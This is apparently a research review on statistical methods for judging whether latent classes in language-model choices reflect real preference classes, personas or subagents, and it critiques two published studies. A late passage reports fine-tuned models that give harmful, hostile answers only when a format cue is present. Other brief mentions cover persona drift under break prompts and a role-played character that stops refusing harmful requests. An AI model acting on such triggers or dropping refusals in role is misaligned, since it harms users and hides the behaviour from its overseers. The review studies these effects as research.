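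For 50 options, a model with two unrestricted classes has 99 parameters (49 scores for each class and one class share). A model with a single ranking and two levels of consistency has only 51. The analyst can compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test, which has 48 degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 65.2. If the unrestricted classes don't fit significantly better, there is no good evidence of two rankings.

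Davis, Burton and Kragt pass on a warning that differences in scale and preference may remain indistinguishable even when a model includes both. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, also treat scale as only one of several reasons why a chooser's scores may rise and fall together. Graded items help distinguish scale from preference. In the earlier gamble, a class half as consistent as the bold class would gamble 44% of the time for $80 and 85% for $160, but it would still be indifferent at $90. A class with a different attitude to risk would be indifferent at a different amount.

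### Classes cut from a continuum

Sessions may also differ only by degree, without forming separate groups. If risk tolerance varies continuously across sessions, a latent class model can still divide it into low, medium and high classes, and all three may pass the tests. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe classes used this way as a few points that approximate a continuous distribution, and add that researchers often want to interpret them as literal subpopulations. Bauer and Curran (2003) showed that mixture models of change over time can extract several classes from a single population merely because its measurements aren't normally distributed.

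Short sessions can't distinguish classes from a continuum. In the urn example, two classes reproduced every three-draw session as well as a continuum did. With ten draws, the continuum gives four, five or six reds in 27% of sessions, while those two classes give them in 14%. A latent class model would then need six classes to match the continuum exactly. If the number of classes keeps rising as the researcher adds questions or sessions, a continuum is a likely explanation. Magidson (2018) notes that in practice BIC often continues to decline as analysts add classes, and that it often suggests too many to interpret easily.

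The covariances between answers can't distinguish two classes from a single continuous trait. In the earlier formula for two classes, the covariance between the answers to two questions is the product of two numbers, one for each question, and a single-factor model gives covariances of the same form. Evidence that distinguishes the two has to come from complete strings of answers.

*Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* recommends comparing the fit of categorical and continuous models. For ten yes/no questions, a common continuous model has 20 parameters, two per question, and gives each session one normally distributed trait. A three-class model has 32 parameters. But classes fit better even for the nonsense adjectives that Arias and colleagues used, so a better fit doesn't show that the classes are types of chooser.

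The way researchers assemble their data can also make one continuous trait look like two categories. *Categories or dimensions*, a review of research on autism, ADHD and language disorders, calls this artificial admixture and cites the example of a study that recruits clinical and nonclinical participants separately and then merges them. Pooling sessions from two formats could have the same effect on a language model's answers, so the researcher should compare the continuous and categorical models within each format as well as in the pooled data.

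A factor mixture model can include both classes and a continuous trait. *Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* describes two earlier studies that compared such models. In a community sample of 700 adults, a single continuum fitted best. In a mixed clinical and nonclinical sample of 362, the preferred model had one continuous factor and two classes, one with symptoms and one without. The difference in recruitment may partly explain why the results differ.

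If a continuous scale of risk tolerance fits a language model's sessions at least as well as separate classes do, the researcher can report how widely the sessions vary on that scale. Any line between "cautious" and "bold" sessions would then be the researcher's own choice, and the researcher couldn't use the number of classes to count personas.

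## Two published findings checked against these controls

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues reported that several preference orderings often predict one language model's choices better than a single ordering does. In 2025, another team sorted nine models into six personas.

### Seven models, four tasks and a test of transitivity

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The people came from the Moral Machine, a survey about such dilemmas, which also supplied human answers. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

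The team first tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices, by measuring how far each trio of options fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, but i beats k only 55% of the time, the deficit is 0.15. For three options listed from best to worst,

deficit = max(0, max(pij, pjk) − pik)

The team judged which options were best by Borda count, an option's average win rate against all the others. They then averaged the deficit over all trios. Sampling error alone produces some deficit, so they also fitted a curve in which an option's win rate can only rise as its lead in Borda count grows, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

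In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real deficit was larger than the simulations could explain. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. In every case they tabulated, the deficit exceeded the simulated average in all eight combinations, so differences between the wordings can't fully explain it. The median excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.0924, for OLMo on moral dilemmas.

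The smallest excesses need some caution because the simulation is only approximately right, even for a perfect Bradley–Terry chooser. If 50 options have scores one point apart, the better of any two neighbouring options wins 73% of the time, but the two middle options differ by 0.020 in Borda count and the top two by only 0.015. No curve based on the Borda difference can reproduce this exactly. Running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry data would show how often it wrongly rejects a single ranking.

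### The mixture and its predictions

The team's mixture gives each component its own Bradley–Terry scores and a probability α of tossing a coin instead of using them:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

With α at 0.2, an option that would otherwise win 88% of the time wins 80%. The coin toss represents cases where a model is unwilling to choose or says it is picking at random.

The fit allows up to five components. To summarise how many matter, the researchers use an effective count, which gives small components less influence:

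effective count = exp(−Σk πk log πk)

Here πk is the weight of component k. In the human answers to the moral dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective count of about 2.6. The counts for the language models were:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
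| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Average | 2.82 | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

With five components and 50 items, the mixture has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for a single Bradley–Terry ranking. To check for overfitting, the team hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden win rates, repeating this five times with different pairs hidden. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as one ranking, with or without the coin toss. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. An overfitted mixture would have done worse on the hidden pairs, so these results support the model.

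The gains were small or absent for cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits with close to one component, but their table lists component counts as high as 4.86 for cities and 3.49 for jokes, so a high count does not guarantee better predictions.

The highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, are the least certain. Both are close to the limit of five, and in simulations with known components, the method recovered the parameters less well when there were five. The paper says that recovery was reliable for up to four components, but its appendix lists simulations with one, two, three and five components, not four.

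### What the researchers conclude

In what Chawla and colleagues call the "parliament of thoughts" interpretation, a language model is a collection of perspectives, and each answer reflects their weighted combination. Millions of people with incompatible values wrote the text the model learned from, and many annotators with different standards gave feedback on its answers. The analogy is to voting theory, in which voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce cyclic preferences as a group.

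Some components look like recognisable outlooks. In the human data, the largest component favours saving children and pregnant women, while the second favours saving doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's components are harder to describe. One favours saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

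A footnote says only that the model behaves "as if" several orderings had generated its choices, and adds, "We do not imply any mechanistic explanation." The paper makes stronger claims elsewhere, for instance that language models may in fact be plural. Because each comparison was made in a fresh context, the data support only the "as if" reading.

The researchers also name comparisons along several dimensions and correlated noise as sources of intransitivity, but they did not fit a model of either to compare with the mixture.

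### Option order is still a possible cause

Testing each order separately seems to remove any position bias, but it can create cycles. In one set of tests, the item with the lower number on the team's list always came first, and in the other set it always came second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and the item shown first gets a bonus of 1. When the lower-numbered item always comes first:

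- item 1 beats item 2 56% of the time
- item 2 beats item 3 56% of the time
- item 3 beats item 1 62% of the time

This is a cycle, even though the chooser has one ranking and a constant habit. Item 2 gets the bonus against item 3 but not against item 1.

Averaging the two orders removes the problem. Item 3 then beats item 2 in 64% of choices, item 2 beats item 1 in 64%, and item 3 beats item 1 in 77%, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A constant position bias therefore can't explain the deficits in the pooled data, where both orders are equally common. But the pooled data combine four wordings, and the ranking of the items could differ between them.

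Wording might therefore explain the pooled result, and position might explain the separate ones. Averaging the two orders within each wording would control for both. The appendix describes an order-averaged version that pools the wordings, but doesn't tabulate its results.

Position bias is a weaker explanation for the cities, because the team listed them from largest to smallest. If a model ranked the cities correctly, a constant bias would produce no violations in one of the two orders, but the excess was positive in both.

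### The letters were never tested separately

The introduction says the results hold after controls for "prompt, order, and label biases", but the team never ran the letter test. The appendix says the letters were chosen "at inference time", which could mean new letters for every call. If the code instead followed the printed algorithm, which draws letters once per pair, a bias toward one letter would favour the same item in all eight combinations.

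If a model were indifferent between all the items but picked its preferred letter only 60% of the time, its average deficit would be about 0.06, given one fixed draw of letters per pair and a very large number of calls. For comparison, the median excesses for moral dilemmas were between 0.026 and 0.092. Real models do prefer some items to others, and a letter habit has less influence on clear preferences, so 0.06 is an upper estimate for a habit of that strength, but it is large enough to make the letter test necessary.

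### The mixture ignores wording and order

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to total wins, with no terms for wording, order or letters. For future work, they suggest a more flexible model that would include prompt order.

Half the wordings in every task give the model a role, so some components may correspond to the roles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, has an effective count of 2.00 on jokes, which is what two equally common components would give. Fitting the mixture separately to the wordings with and without a role would test this.

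The number of components is also only weakly related to the intransitivity the components are supposed to explain. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit had a single component even though the transitivity test rejected a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas is one of them, with a median excess of 0.033. OLMo on half-lives has one component and an excess of 0.077, among the five largest in the study. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between excess and effective count is only about 0.31.

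In those eight cases, something other than a mixture of rankings must be causing the violations. The same thing could also be causing those in the other 20.

### One ranking with unequal noise

One candidate is that a model is more certain about some options than others. Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they include the Thurstonian model from Mazeika and colleagues. But the earlier Thurstonian example with unequal variances violated the condition. The violation is larger for three options with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3:

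| Comparison | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 over option 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 99.98% |
| Option 2 over option 3 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 57% |
| Option 1 over option 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 63% |

Option 1 should beat option 3 at least 99.98% of the time, so the deficit is 0.37.

A mixture of two rankings could produce nearly the same choices. If option 1 always ranked above option 2, and option 3 ranked last in 60% of comparisons and first in the other 40%, the three win rates would be 100%, 60% and 60%. Each is within four percentage points of the rate in the table. An analyst could then report two rankings when there is only one, with one uncertain option.

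Unequal variances can't explain a cycle in the majority choices, however, because with normally distributed noise the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle. If their win rates are accurate and don't come from the letters, a Thurstonian model can't reproduce them.

Majority cycles don't rule out every kind of independent noise. Suppose each option's utility is a random pick from three equally likely numbers: 2, 4 or 9 for the first option, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. All three have an average utility of 5.

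The published example shows that majority cycles occur, but not how common they are. The appendix is supposed to include results for weak stochastic transitivity, which majority cycles violate, but its table contains only the strong version and a third measure.

The terminology can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, study comparisons with numerical margins, such as basketball scores. They call a trio cyclical if its margins don't add up. For example, if x beats y by 2 points and y beats z by 2, x should beat z by 4. If x beats z by only 1, the trio counts as cyclical, even though x still comes first and z last. Chawla and colleagues used a transitivity test that draws on related work by the same two statisticians. That test can likewise reject a single ranking without finding a cycle in the ordinary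 sense.

### Factual questions as a negative control

The questions about cities and isotopes are a useful negative control because they have correct answers. Finding several components in a model's responses to them can't show that the model has several sets of values.

The mixture still had more than one component for four of the seven models on half-lives, and clearly more than one for four models on cities. OLMo's effective count was 4.86 on cities and 2.43 on moral dilemmas. The average counts for the two factual tasks, 2.31 and 2.36, were higher than the 2.02 for jokes, which are a matter of taste.

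Chawla and colleagues attribute the components on factual questions to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% rank Denver as the third-largest city in the set, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. The researchers interpret the components on moral questions and jokes as value pluralism.

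The distinction between confusion and pluralism comes from the subject of the questions, not from the fitted statistical model. An AI could also be confused about a character in a moral dilemma. To support the pluralist reading, researchers would need a result that confusion can't produce, such as moral components that also predict the reasons the AI gives for its choices.

Denver also illustrates the argument about unequal noise. If the components differed only in Denver's position, the mixture would be the same as a single ranking with an uncertain score for Denver. The real components may differ in other ways, but the cities with the most violations were those whose scores differed most between components.

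### Six personas from nine models

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, looked for types of language model. They had GPT-4o write 640 statements about four outlooks: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. Models rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers reduced each model's ratings to four scores and used latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for continuous scores. They found six personas, including a "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and a "Structured Institutionalist".

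Each unit in the analysis is a whole model, so these personas are at most types of model, and they are based on very little data. The first version of the paper reports experiments on 28 models, but the profile analysis used only nine. Three of the six personas contain one model each, and the other three contain two.

Nine models with four scores each provide 36 numbers. The published formula gives every profile its own means, variances and correlations, so six profiles need 89 parameters. If a profile shrinks around a single model, the probability density at that point also grows without limit, which can make the fit arbitrarily good. BIC therefore has no minimum unless the software sets a lower limit on variance.

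Li and colleagues used BIC to choose the number of profiles, testing two to six but never one. They chose six, the highest number they tried, so a model with more profiles might have had a better BIC.

The names may also be misleading. InternLM 2.5 20B, the "Disillusioned Egalitarian", has the highest egalitarian score of the nine models but agreed least with the egalitarian statements, with an average rating of 4.22. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest score but agreed most, at 4.56. Across the nine models, the correlation between score and average rating is about −0.9. The sign of a factor is arbitrary until the analyst fixes it, so its sign may have been reversed here.

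The hierarchy scores have a similar problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest score and belongs to the persona that trusts institutions and leadership, but its average agreement with the hierarchy statements (3.44) is tied for the lowest.

The study also had few format controls. All models saw the same wording and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The instructions for writing the statements didn't ask for reverse-keyed items, and the paper describes no reverse scoring. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.99 for all four outlooks, but with 160 items this requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.5. Response bias could account for much of that correlation, as it did in the one-directional questionnaires that Meyer and colleagues studied.

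There is some evidence that the ratings are stable. When the researchers told the models that people would see their answers, no average changed by more than 0.18 points. Feedback had a much larger effect. When the researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its previous answer and said that none of five other participants agreed, its average rating for individualism fell from 4.04 to 2.98. That drop is more than three times the original gap between the highest and lowest averages of the nine models, which ranged from 3.90 to 4.21.

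### Results and the cheapest next experiments

| Control | Chawla and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One class allowed | Passed | Failed |
| Enough units for the number of classes | Uncertain near the limit of five | Failed |
| Several linked answers per unit | Failed | Passed |
| Different wordings | Passed for intransitivity, not run for components | Not run |
| Option order or scale direction | Both orders used, but position bias not ruled out | Not run |
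| Letters | Not run | Does not apply |
| Reverse-keyed items | Does not apply | Not run |
| Negative control | Failed on factual questions | Not run |
| Single ranking with unequal noise | Not run | Does not apply |
| Prediction of unseen answers | Passed for new pairs, not run for new formats | Not run |

Chawla and colleagues could run several of the missing checks without collecting new data. They could average the two orders within each wording, count the majority cycles, and fit the Thurstonian model with unequal variances to the same training pairs. That model has 98 free parameters for 50 items, compared with the mixture's 254. If it predicted the hidden pairs equally well, there would be little reason to prefer several rankings. They could also apply the mixture to data simulated from one ranking with format effects.

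The letter test needs new calls, but not many. Qwen 2.5 14B is a good choice because it had several components on all four tasks, and collecting its original answers took 0.9 GPU-hours. Running every comparison with the letters assigned both ways round would take about 1.8 GPU-hours. If the deficits and the extra components disappeared after averaging over the letters, the original result for that model would probably be an artefact of the labels.

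The easiest step for Li and colleagues is to correct the direction of the scores and fit a single profile to the existing data. They could then refit the profiles to the ratings from the prompt about people seeing the answers, and check whether the same models still group together. Reversing the scale for all 640 statements would take 5,760 new calls for the nine models, or 17,920 for all 28. Using all 28 would give the analysis more units, but many of them are smaller versions of the original nine and so are not fully independent.

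## When a class may be called a persona or a subagent

Researchers don't agree on what a persona is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the word has no precise definition for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reserve the word for a stable profile that observers can recognise in other contexts and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A latent class can pass every format check and still not meet this definition, because it may last only ten questions and affect nothing else the model does.

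The table lists four names, from weakest to strongest. Each name needs its own evidence and all the evidence for the names above it.

| Name | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Response pattern | Several classes fit better than one | Agreed practice |
| Preference class | The classes pass the format, placebo, invariance and membership checks | Invariance testing is agreed practice; requiring the whole set is a proposal |
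| Persona | The class lasts through a conversation, returns on retest and predicts behaviour in other tasks | Agreed practice for human traits; a proposal for classes of AI choices |
| Subagent | A part of the system has goals of its own that influence its choices, as shown by changing that part | A proposal |

The order is also a proposal, and it applies only to names for fitted classes. A researcher who found a goal-directed part inside a network in some other way wouldn't need a latent class, and a part with one narrow goal might not resemble a character.

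### Lasting through a conversation

To test persistence, the researcher assigns each session to a class from an early set of questions, continues the conversation on a neutral subject, and asks new questions after, say, 5 and 20 turns. Each question goes into its own copy of the conversation, as in the branching design. The early class labels should predict the later answers better than the same labels shuffled across sessions.

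A model can also lose a persona partway through a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes three ways models drifted from their usual assistant character: a single prompt designed to break it, slow escalation by the user, and conversations whose subject itself caused the drift. The neutral stretch should avoid all three, and the researcher should report how many turns the class lasted.

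A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin with Qwen 3 32B suggests that a persona persists partly through internal states computed in earlier turns, and not only because the model stays consistent with its own earlier words. They took a conversation that had drawn the model into speaking as a conscious being, left the text unchanged, and moved the stored internal states from the model's own earlier turns about 15% toward the assistant character. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The result is preliminary and comes from one conversation.

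### Returning on retest

A new session has no memory of an old one, so a retest has to replay the saved opening and ask the questions again. For one item, retest reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between sessions:

reliability = variance between sessions / (variance between sessions + variance within sessions)

For the earlier pair of equally common classes, which answer yes 90% and 10% of the time, the reliability of a single item is 0.64. With rates of 60% and 40%, the variance between sessions is 0.01 and the variance within them is 0.24, so the reliability is only 0.04. Summing ten such items raises the reliabilities to 0.95 and 0.29, so a longer questionnaire helps, but the scores remain unreliable when the classes differ as little as the second pair.

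Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, show that noise can easily be mistaken for variety. They gave models the age, gender, party and other details of real survey respondents and asked the models to answer as those people. In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. They also tested common remedies, including raising the temperature, telling the model to be diverse and inventing a life story. These weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person answer more randomly.

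On Qwen3.8-27B, retest reliability with the remedies was 33–59% of the human level. People retook the same survey after ten days, whereas the simulated retest compared two independent answers from the same persona. People moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of answers, and simulated respondents did so on 14.9–18.1%.

The remedies aren't responsible for the whole shortfall, because plain demographic prompts reached only 52% of the human level after the same adjustment to match the survey's totals for each party. The shortfall also depends on the model. On Gemma 4, all but one of the remedies kept reliability at 85% or more of the human level.

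High reliability is easy to produce artificially. When Bang and colleagues made each simulated person give its most likely answers more often, reliability on Qwen rose to 93–99% of the human level, but the correlations between opinions moved further from the human ones. A temperature near zero would have a similar effect on any class. The retest should therefore use the original temperature and reworded questions, so that high reliability doesn't merely reflect repetition of the same reply.

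Bang and colleagues' solution gave each simulated person stable values, a level of interest in politics and specific disagreements with their party. It reached 95% of human reliability on Qwen, and 90% with reworded questions. To check whether longer prompts were responsible, the team replaced these attributes with hobbies and daily routines. The error in the correlations rose from 1.68 to 2.10, compared with a difference of 1.10 between two human samples.

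### Predicting behaviour in other tasks

A model's answers to a questionnaire may be reliable without describing how it behaves elsewhere. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to each model 30 times. The answers yielded five traits, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies for the same traits.

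The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings can't fully explain such a low correlation, because they would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For caution, people and AI judges agreed well about which models were more guarded (0.63), but the models' own answers correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero.

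Contreras's sample is only 25 units, each a whole model, so the result doesn't show that classes of sessions within one model would fail the same way. The questionnaire may also have evoked a "survey-taking" persona that disappears in ordinary conversation. Even so, a class found only in questionnaire answers would not qualify as a persona under the definition here, because it wouldn't extend to other tasks.

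The choice of judge also matters. On a trait that combined helpfulness and engagement, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. A researcher who used only AI judges could have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Measuring actions directly, such as by counting refusals or dollars given away, avoids some of this risk.

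Preferences predict some behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how five models ranked 72 entities and then observed the models in separate queries. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice on which of two entities a user should donate to. The models also refused more often to give this advice about entities they ranked low. When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite and two showed no clear effect. On complex tasks that required several actions, preferences made no detectable difference.

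The prediction may work so well for donation advice because that task is close to the original question. Predicting choices in a less similar task is stronger evidence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from answers to direct questions and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves complicate the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model secured for itself.

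For classes within one model, the researcher can use the questionnaire answers to assign each session to a class, then start a new session with the same opening but a different task, such as dividing $100 with a stranger. Errors in class assignment will hide part of any difference between the classes, as they do when the researcher tabulates class membership against format. The researcher should also check how well the format alone predicts choices in the new task.

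### Lee and colleagues' formal account of subagents

A subagent needs goals, and a utility function can predict choices without showing that any goals exist. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by telling seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred text written for a high-ranked outcome over text written for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Text written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. The result shows that a coherent ranking needn't act as an incentive, though it doesn't rule out goals that affect other behaviour.

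Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical definition of the parts themselves. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and take the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility for that agent. They chose this utility because training a language model amounts to maximising the log-probability of its training text. The parts combine by logarithmic pooling:

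P(o) = P1(o)^β1 × … × Pn(o)^βn / Z

The weights β add up to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. A part benefits from joining the whole if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution:

gain = Σo P(o) log Pi(o) − Σo Pi(o) log Pi(o)

Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and another gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. Pooling them with equal weights gives about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the outcome they both favour has become more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that, when there are at least three outcomes, groups with any number of parts exist in which every part gains.

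They also prove that two parts with different distributions can't both gain from pooling when there are only two outcomes. If one part chooses x 90% of the time and the other 60%, the equal-weight pool chooses it 79% of the time, which is better for the second part and worse for the first. A single forced choice therefore can't reveal a group whose parts all gain. The theorem doesn't rule out such a group in a series of answers, which has more than two possible outcomes.

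Another problem is that a latent class model combines its classes by a weighted average instead of a product. Lee and colleagues prove that under averaging, no part can gain without another losing. The classes therefore can't form a mutually beneficial group as Lee and colleagues define it, however well the model fits the data.

Switching to a statistical model that multiplies the parts' probabilities wouldn't identify the parts either. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split this way into any number of different parts, from two upward. Suppose an AI model chooses x 70% of the time. Two equally weighted parts that choose x 82% and 54% of the time pool to 70%, but so do parts that choose it 96% and 19% of the time, so both pairs fit the same choice data. A related theorem lets the researcher fix some parts in advance and add at least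 two others that reproduce the original distribution, so almost any favourite persona could be included.

Requiring every part to gain rules out some ways of dividing the pool into parts, but more than one remains. If the researcher raises an outcome's utility for one of two equally weighted parts and lowers it by the same amount for the other, the pool stays the same. The gains change continuously, so both parts still gain if the adjustment is small enough.

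There is also a dispute about whether these distributions should be called agents. By this definition, a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance favours rain. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which an agent's predictions guide its actions and so also serve as its goals. This is more plausible for a language model than for a forecaster, since the model's probabilities determine what it writes, but a loaded die's probabilities also determine how it lands.

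Lee and colleagues use the framework to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a helpful character is supposed to make its opposite easier to evoke. They prove that, under certain conditions, increasing the weight on one part requires increasing the weight on an opposing part. They caution that terms such as "persona" are heuristic names for components of the probability model, which needn't correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona inside a network.

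### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence for a part has to come from something other than the choices used to infer it. Researchers can record a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and look for a direction in them that corresponds to a trait. They can then add that direction to the activations and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked models to choose which of two tasks to complete and fitted a utility to each of 6,000 tasks. They found a direction in the activations that predicted these utilities. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the direction to one task's words and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the strength and sign. The team ran every pair in both orders,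 and a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results rule out a habit of choosing one slot as the explanation, which a good statistical fit can't do.

Steering with the direction also worked when prompts gave the model other personas, moving the choice from about 5% to 95% on average across six of them. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the ordinary assistant's, yet predictions from the direction found in the assistant correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. Prompted personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating tasks, which counts against treating each one as a separate part with its own preferences. The evidence is mixed for larger models. Steering didn't work on Qwen-3.5-122B with the methods the team tried, and directions didn't transfer between its default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

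Steering can change a model's language more than its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward altruism, which raised its average gift to another player from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. When they steered it toward forgiveness, an AI judge rated its replies as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in several games. For example, it wrote about rebuilding trust while sending a cautious $30 to a player who had betrayed it.

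A researcher with a promising preference class could adapt these methods as follows:

1. Find a direction that separates the classes, using activations from half of the questions.
2. Add it to sessions from one class and check whether their choices on the other questions move toward the other class's pattern, in both orders.
3. Repeat the test with random directions of the same size and with placebo items.
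4. Measure actions in a different task as well as answers.

Success would show that the class has an internal basis, which would strengthen the case for calling it a persona. It could also help decide whether the choice data reflect distinct classes or a continuum. Beckmann and Butlin report partial evidence that models settle into a few stable regions of activation space, including an assistant region and an "evil" one, rather than varying smoothly between characters.

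But a direction that makes a model more generous may be more like a dial than an agent. To call part of a model a subagent, the researcher would need to isolate that part and show that it pursues the same end by different means. If a part appears to favour saving money, the model should still tend to choose the cheaper option when that option moves to another slot or requires an extra step. Suppressing the part should remove this tendency in all these cases while leaving other goals and general ability largely intact. None of the steering experiments above isolates a part in this way.

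### Personas that depend on the format

Strict controls could discard a real persona because a particular format triggers it. For example, the preamble "You are a professional comedian" might change a model's values across many subjects. A researcher who treated the preamble as a nuisance variable would dismiss the resulting class as an artefact.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that even a trivial cue can have broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to general questions unrelated to code. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the flawed code examples, the rate of such answers rose sharply, to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the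 training data was flawed code. Dubiński and colleagues call such patterns "conditional personas".

These models had unusual training, and most of their answers remained acceptable even with the cue. Still, a membership check would show a strong association with format, and discarding the class for that reason would hide a serious safety problem.

The better course is to record the class as conditional, naming its trigger, and then test whether the trigger changes choices on new content. The researcher should balance the order and letters within each condition, reword the trigger, and compare it with an unrelated preamble of the same length. Different explanations predict different results:

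| What the trigger changes | Original questions, options swapped | New subjects, lettered options | New subjects, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter habit | Same letter, different content | Same letter | No consistent change |
| Answers on one subject | Same content | No change | No change |
| A broader set of values | Same content | Change in the predicted direction | Change in the predicted direction |

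Only the last row supports calling a class a conditional persona, and the class must also pass the persistence, retest and behaviour tests while the trigger is present. If the pattern ends when the trigger is removed, researchers should report that.

A model's behavior can change broadly even when it is only playing a shallow role. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. The new tasks should therefore include some where the role conflicts with the model's usual values.

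### "Subagent" as a description

Some philosophers would reject the demand for an internal part. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models, as Beckmann and Butlin discuss. One could extend the view to say that a model has several subagents whenever describing it as having them gives accurate and manageable predictions. People explain one another's behaviour by their desires without looking inside their brains, so it may seem unfair to hold AI to a higher standard.

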